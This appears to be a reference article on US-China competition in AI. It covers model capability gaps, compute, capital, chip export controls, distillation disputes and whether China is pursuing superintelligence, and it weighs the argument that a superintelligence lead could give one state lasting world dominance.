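# US-China competition in military, surveillance and cyber AI, and the risk of one state dominating through superintelligence

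## What the competition is about, and the terms used to describe it

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. Much of the rivalry is ordinary competition, between companies for customers and between governments over chips, technical standards and allies. Both states also use AI in their armed forces, intelligence services and cyber operations. Some people further claim that one of the two may soon build a machine far more intelligent than people, and that the state holding it could permanently dominate every other state.

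Nobody has built such a machine. But according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, can now complete complex jobs, and AI systems have begun to improve themselves with minimal human intervention. Coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

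### The argument, link by link

The larger claim, that one state could dominate through superintelligence, depends on several premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true. People who make the claim tend to present it as a single idea.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| China is building AI for state power. | *How far China is behind the United States in AI, and what it invests*; *What the Chinese military buys and fields*; *AI in Chinese surveillance, and its export*; *AI in state cyber operations* |
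| A lead in AI yields military and economic advantage. | *What the Chinese military buys and fields*; *AI in state cyber operations*; *Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance* |
| With superintelligence, that advantage becomes decisive. | *Whether superintelligence would give one state decisive military power* |
| The advantage would last. | *Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance* |
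| The result would be a more unequal world. | *Whether one state's dominance would entrench global inequality* |
| Therefore one side must win. | *Whether China is trying to build superintelligence*; *The case for staying ahead of China and the case against racing* |

The conclusion depends on an assumption missing from the other premises, that China is also racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be. A government can equip its police with face recognition and its army with drones while taking little interest in superintelligence, so China's use of AI for state power does not prove that it is in such a race. Whether the winner would dominate is a separate question, which would be worth asking even if China had no AI industry.

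*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning that runs from a lead in AI to lasting power, and calls it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI first takes over the research that improves AI. Progress then speeds up, and whoever reached that point first extends their lead. The leader uses its AI for weapons research and gains the means to disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Finally, it stops all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. This assumes that the leader can control its AI. Those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence accept most of the sequence but deny that any state would win. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting one country overpower the rest.

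The dominance doctrine does not by itself imply that the United States should race. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz shows that this conclusion depends on four further conditions. AI that confers world domination must be possible in principle, American domination must be good, and the United States must be able to build the system soon enough to justify the investment. Racing must also remain the best option after China reacts, perhaps with a crash programme of its own or, in the extreme case, a pre-emptive strike. Most of the public argument concerns this last condition and takes the others for granted.

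### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An example would be a single system that could do the work of both a firm's lawyers and its programmers. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could outperform the best scientists in every field.

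Official documents use these terms differently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is much closer to ASI. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI has a less demanding meaning. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the same Commission, it means broadly capable AI, with no implied comparison to the human mind, and Chinese policy ties it to goals such as factory productivity. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may therefore think it refers to a superintelligence programme when the drafters meant industrial software.

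A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a frontier model in 2025 but no longer is. *Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. By Luong's figures, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run in the same comparison.

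That gap is partly due to *export controls*, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. It has since allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues read as a sign that the US government does not consistently behave as if it were in a race.

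*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the reasoning of its own R1 model to train smaller models that cost less to run. Distilling someone else's model can cause a diplomatic dispute. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", and the Chinese government calls the accusation unfounded.

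*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology after its invention, either to rivals or through a country's own economy or army. Beijing's "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, which sets targets for putting AI into industry, science and public services, is a policy for domestic diffusion. A country needs domestic diffusion to benefit from a technological lead, but diffusion to rivals erodes that lead, so opposing sides of an argument can both use the word.

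An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design a still better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. For example, one system might take a year to design its successor, and the successor might then design the next in a month.

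The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for superiority great enough to let a project or state "achieve complete world domination". A country would have such an advantage, for example, if it could destroy every other country's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation, which no country can do today.

### Lead, dominance and lock-in

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish a lead, dominance and lock-in. A state has a lead if it is ahead now. It has dominance if it can impose its terms on others, and lock-in if nobody can undo that dominance.

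A large lead can still fall short of dominance. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger but failed to achieve its political goals. The comparison is imperfect because the essay asks what it would take to impose one's will without unacceptable moral harm, and a government that did not care about that harm would need a smaller advantage. But China is a nuclear power with an industrial base to match America's, so the United States would need a larger advantage over China than it needed in any of those wars.

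An intelligence explosion is supposed to carry a state over that bar by stretching a small lead into a huge one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that AI which improves itself would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How far the gap widens depends on the shape of the growth. A standard model, which Ord examines and then generalises, is

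dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the capability of the AI, k is a constant, and r expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, six months late. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a fixed ratio: twice as capable today, twice as capable next year. If r is greater than 1, the ratio itself keeps growing. If r is less than 1, it shrinks, and the rival slowly draws level in relative terms. So the familiar assertion that any early lead must become unbeatable is true for some values of r and false for others. It also assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work. Ord adds a physical limit: a spell of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once the time that one generation of AI needs to produce the next could shrink no further.

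Lock-in requires even more. Bostrom calls its complete form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A state would approach this if it used its superiority to shut down every foreign AI programme and keep them shut. Some people fear lock-in, while others partly hope for it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies turn superior AI into a durable advantage. However, Amadori and colleagues note that a victorious state might not stay stable internally, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

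### Who is competing

In Washington, the White House sets AI policy, the Commerce Department administers the export controls, and the Pentagon buys military AI. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. The commission can only advise, but its recommendations have shaped the debate. Private companies build the models, and the leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nvidia designs the chips that Chinese firms most want.

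The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national AI plans within limits set by the Communist Party. In China too, companies do most of the building. Luong's partial list of the top laboratories includes DeepSeek, the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, MiniMax, and Z.ai, a spinoff of Tsinghua University that the United States put on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched leading US models when it was released, according to The Straits Times.

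Two parts of the Chinese state matter to the competition independently of the laboratories, and neither needs superintelligence for most of what it does. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Communist Party, wants AI for sensing, command and weapons. The public security organs (the Ministry of Public Security and the police forces under it) want AI for watching the population.

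Third countries also play a part in the competition. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Chinese companies have gained remote access to Nvidia chips through data centres in places such as Malaysia. Both powers are also recruiting partner countries. Kommersant's *«Миру следует опасаться китайского превосходства в области ИИ»*, a Russian review of the world press from August 2026, reports that Pax Silica, an American programme to secure supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 partners. It also reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a rival, Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, aimed partly at the Global South.

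### How the idea of a race grew

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the concept of a decisive strategic advantage. The American fear of losing to China had a separate origin. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies then used that fear. In one case, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and Transformer acknowledges that some people who make such claims are sincere.

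For several years, "the AI race" could mean little more than economic competition. The House Armed Services Committee used the phrase in 2020. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some of its officials later adopted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

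According to Mateusz, that stronger idea became prominent in 2024, mostly because of two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, published that June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would overwhelm even nuclear-armed rivals and that "the free world must prevail". In October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a defence rating that would give the project national priority over other orders. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive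 advantage. Two of the commissioners were still arguing for the project in February 2025, in an interview with Axios (2025).

After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration still spoke of a "race" but changed what winning meant. Several of his advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than Chinese, which makes the race a contest over market share. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan nonetheless opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also changed its emphasis. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

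By 2026, talk of winning was accompanied by talk of diplomacy and of AI's dangers. In the spring, the two governments were weighing official discussions about AI, according to Transformer. On September 13, Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". Within weeks Amodei, who had done much to spread the case for staying ahead, published a long essay warning that AI posed an existential threat. In its annual report that autumn, the Commission accused the PLA of seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026).

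## How far China is behind the United States in AI, and what it invests

A country can lead in AI by having the most capable models, the most compute, the most capital, or the widest use of AI across its economy and government. The United States leads by a wide margin in compute and capital, and by several months in model capability. The evidence on adoption is thin and mixed. People who disagree about whether China is catching up or falling behind are often measuring different things.

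### Models

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into one index. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Government testers get similar figures. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields and kept two private so that developers could not train on them. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, than to the American models of that spring, with which DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level. Britain's AI Security Institute, which looked only at open-weight models, found that the best Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according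 to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The British figures show the gap shrinking, while CAISI believes it is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites a third result, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that the gap has stayed about the same. A single release can change any of these trends. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

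Another widely quoted figure suggests a much smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. But a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index this year. That is about 5% of GPT-5.2's score of roughly 152, but it is also close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

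The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 immediately topped a popular coding leaderboard, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did much worse on cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

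All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released to the public, so the American lead may be longer than it appears. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

### Compute

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China published in May 2026, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the performance of each chip. Anthropic quotes his results for a very productive Huawei, which makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median scenario, which is less favourable to China, Huawei makes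 half as many chips, and its computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from just under 3% to 1% by 2027.

Huawei's share falls in both scenarios even though its output doubles. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. The two companies' published plans imply that it will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Chinese factories on manufacturing technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

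Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip this year, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a newer Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If that chip is the Ascend 950, the number is midway between McGuire's two forecast scenarios, which assumed 500,000 and one million.

McGuire compares only two companies, and each country has others. Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in the year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In the United States, Google and Amazon design large numbers of chips for their own data centres.

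Chinese companies have bought some Nvidia chips legally, smuggled others, and rented many more in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Even so, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace worldwide at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

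Users of Chinese AI have noticed the shortage. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, because it needs the chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

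### Capital

Nobody has published a reliable total for what China spends on AI. The money comes from central government funds, local subsidies, state-directed bank loans and private companies, and some of it falls under more than one of these categories. The best-documented part is the national semiconductor fund, which has received nearly $100 billion since 2014. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* also reports that the government set aside $8.5 billion for young AI companies in 2025. City districts compete for start-ups too, and one in Hangzhou paid $2.5 million to attract a company that uses AI for chemistry.

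AI investment in the United States is mostly private and far larger than in China. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) lists four companies' planned capital spending for the year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Not all of this is for AI, but Amazon alone plans to spend more than twice as much this year as China's chip fund has received since 2014.

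Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, invested 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) between July and September, up 60% on a year earlier, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. At that pace it would spend about $30 billion in a year, a seventh of what Amazon plans to spend. McGuire found that the US cloud industry as a whole was also outspending China's by seven to one in late 2025, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027.

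McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot buy enough chips to fill more data centres. If so, the capital gap is partly a result of the compute gap rather than a separate disadvantage. Weak revenue probably also plays a part. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026).

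### Adoption, electricity and talent

Anthropic worries that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in factories, government and the army. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that China has long had the opposite problem. He calls it a "diffusion deficit", meaning that China invents well but spreads its inventions slowly. His main example is cloud computing, which Chinese businesses use at half the American rate. This evidence is indirect, since a company can rent servers without using AI, but businesses that don't use the cloud will find most AI harder to adopt. China does lead in robots, according to Stanford's index.

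China is also competing for adoption abroad, where its free models have done well. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. One of them, the coding company Cursor, adapted a Chinese open-weight model and can therefore charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

China's clearest strength is electricity, which data centres need in enormous amounts. China generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and that electricity is of little use without chips to run on it. Cheap, plentiful power does help China get by with worse chips, because it can run systems that use more electricity. A Huawei system that links 384 processors draws nearly four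 times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

China has many strong AI researchers, but most of those who move to the United States stay there. Its researchers write 41% of the most important AI papers, by Stanford's count. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some well-known scientists have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but Qian considers them exceptions. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The United States benefits, because researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of its top AI scientists.

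### How export controls work, and how they have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires companies to get a licence before they send powerful chips to China. It measures a chip mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines the speed of its calculations with the precision of the numbers it handles. The bureau can loosen or tighten the rules without changing the TPP threshold by changing how it reviews licence applications. It refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial" and may approve them under "case-by-case review". Other controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, and a blacklist called the Entity List restricts sales to named organisations.

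The first broad controls, in October 2022, banned sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. In November 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, to the controls. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

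From mid-2025 the United States mostly loosened its chip export controls. It allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. In September it tightened one rule, automatically extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year. The largest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing export applications for Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25% tariff, third-party testing in the United States, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

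McGuire had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports of the H200 so that Chinese companies would buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping such chips to China, but did not explain why.

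A day earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute. Until then, the law covered chip sales but not remote use, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model on banned chips in Malaysia. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the total processing performance of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

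### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Statements by Chinese executives are some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and Lau expects delays to Tencent's next models. The executives could be saying this to get the rules loosened, but the usage limits at DeepSeek and Moonshot also suggest a shortage, since the companies lose customers by imposing them.

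Export controls have not kept American chips out of China, which weakens the usual objection that Chinese models stay within months of the frontier anyway. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. So China's position is partly due to American hardware, and we cannot tell from the record since 2022 how Chinese laboratories would do under controls that worked.

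Ding objects to the controls on longer-term grounds, arguing that they push China to build a chip industry that the United States cannot influence. Nvidia has long made a similar case. There are signs of such an industry. Forkast reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and expects their capacity to exceed domestic demand in 2028. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If the training succeeds, it will show that Chinese hardware can be used to train frontier models.

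A rising share of the Chinese market is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Huawei's share goes up if Nvidia's sales collapse, even if Huawei makes no more chips. It is also hard to know how much of China's push for self-sufficiency the controls caused. China started its chip fund eight years before the controls, and it has kept out Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could speed up the Chinese effort but that results are "going to take a while".

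Both sides could be right, over different periods. The controls seem to reduce China's computing power now, and they may help it to make its own chips in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to transform national power within two or three years should care mostly about the first effect. Ding expects the transformation to take a decade or more, so the second effect worries him. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia would like to sell them chips, so each company's argument also suits its commercial interests.

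### Distillation

Distillation lets Chinese laboratories draw on American compute indirectly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. After OpenAI has paid once for the expensive reasoning behind such answers, the researchers can reuse them indefinitely.

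On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers everywhere use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output.

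American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Reuters revealed the exchange in an investigation that NDTV carries in full as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. Government policy encourages distillation to put small, cheap models into factories, but none of the documents told companies to distil American models in particular.

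A US official told Reuters that Washington considers the practice the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains. The examples Reuters describes involve research projects and smaller models, and provide little information about how Moonshot built Kimi K3.

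A distilled model does not acquire all of the stronger model's abilities, and training it still takes chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can help a laboratory narrow the gap with the leader, but the laboratory would need something else to move ahead.

### China's own draft controls

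China has also begun to restrict exports. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts anything already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

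The proposal suggests that Beijing believes it has technology worth withholding. It also gives the government a way to slow the release of open models later, if it decides that free distribution helps rivals more than it helps China.

### What a lag of a year would mean

A lag in months is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If two countries both improve at that rate, the gap between them is

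gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With task length doubling about every 3.6 months, the leader's models can manage tasks about 10 times as long as those of a rival 12 months behind, and about 100 times as long as those of a rival 24 months behind. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a rival one year behind would manage tasks of about 2.7 hours, and a rival two years behind about 16 minutes.

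| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 times | 3.2 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 64 times | 10 times |

China's average lag of seven months equals roughly a fourfold gap, while the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be a gap of 10 to 100 times. These figures depend heavily on the pace of progress. The four-month column uses the rate from scaling01's blog post on Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and cuts the two-year gap by more than a third. At half METR's pace, a two-year lead would produce the same gap as a one-year lead at METR's full pace. The calculation also assumes steady exponential growth on both sides, the case in Ord's model where the ratio stays fixed.

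None of these multiples measures power. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, many with answers that a computer can check, and a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not ten times as useful to a government. Both countries' models can do a two-hour job, for example. Chips also matter because they determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and China may be further behind in chips than its lag in months suggests. It may be less far behind in other respects, because building ships and training soldiers take more than the ability to complete long software tasks.

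Organisations also take time to change. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He accepts that self-improving AI could spread faster, but doubts Anthropic's expectation that an army could reorganise around each new model in weeks.

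## Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

People who say that China is racing may mean that it wants to use AI throughout its economy and government, to match the best American models, or to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Each aim should produce different evidence, and only the third would put China in the race that the dominance doctrine describes.

| Aim | Plans and budgets | Compute | Laboratories and secrecy |
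|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI widely | Adoption targets for industry and public services | Chips spread among many users, mostly running finished models | Cheap models that anyone can download |
| Matching the US frontier | Money for chips, basic research and leading laboratories | Large training runs at several companies | Laboratories measure themselves against American models and publish when it wins them users |
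| Reaching superintelligence first | A central programme with a deadline and first call on resources | The best chips gathered in a few places and used to automate AI research | Leaders name superintelligence as the goal or go quiet, and researchers and models drop out of sight |

Some evidence fits every row, such as subsidies for chipmakers, which would help with all three aims. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* divides the competition differently, into a sprint to a benchmark, an arms race built on secrecy and denial, an innovation contest with many winners, and a never-ending contest for users. It places the United States mostly in the first two and China increasingly in the last two.

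### The government's plans

The evidence that Beijing wants to use AI widely is very strong. The AI+ initiative first appeared in a government work report in 2024, and by late 2025 the Party's Central Committee wanted to advance it "across the board" in the next Five-Year Plan, according to China Daily (2025). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

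There is also good evidence that Beijing wants to match the frontier of AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a world leader in AI and other technologies. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) adds that the plan supports research on high-performance chips, new model architectures and core algorithms. Beijing would have little need for new architectures if it only wanted factories to use existing models.

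China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in one clause, which encourages researchers to "explore" ways of developing it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages and infers that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI would mean.

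Luong reads the Chinese term translated as "AGI" as meaning only broadly capable AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, accepts that reading for 2017 but not for 2026, since the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately from AGI. That is a good argument that the drafters meant something more ambitious than a chatbot, but it does not show that they meant superintelligence, and "explore" is a weak commitment compared with the targets in the AI+ initiative.

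China's leaders have at least heard the case for AGI. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. It is unclear how far such briefings have changed policy. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

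### What the laboratories want

Several Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described three bets on how to reach it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, telling the company's annual conference that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would go on to surpass humans and improve itself. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

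More recently, Z.ai has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Some of this is salesmanship. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, an essay on Wu's speech, describes a "faith gap" in Chinese technology companies, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots. But Qian has found many more people who name AGI as their goal, including heads of state-backed institutes, and thinks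 their ideas are too similar to be coordinated messaging.

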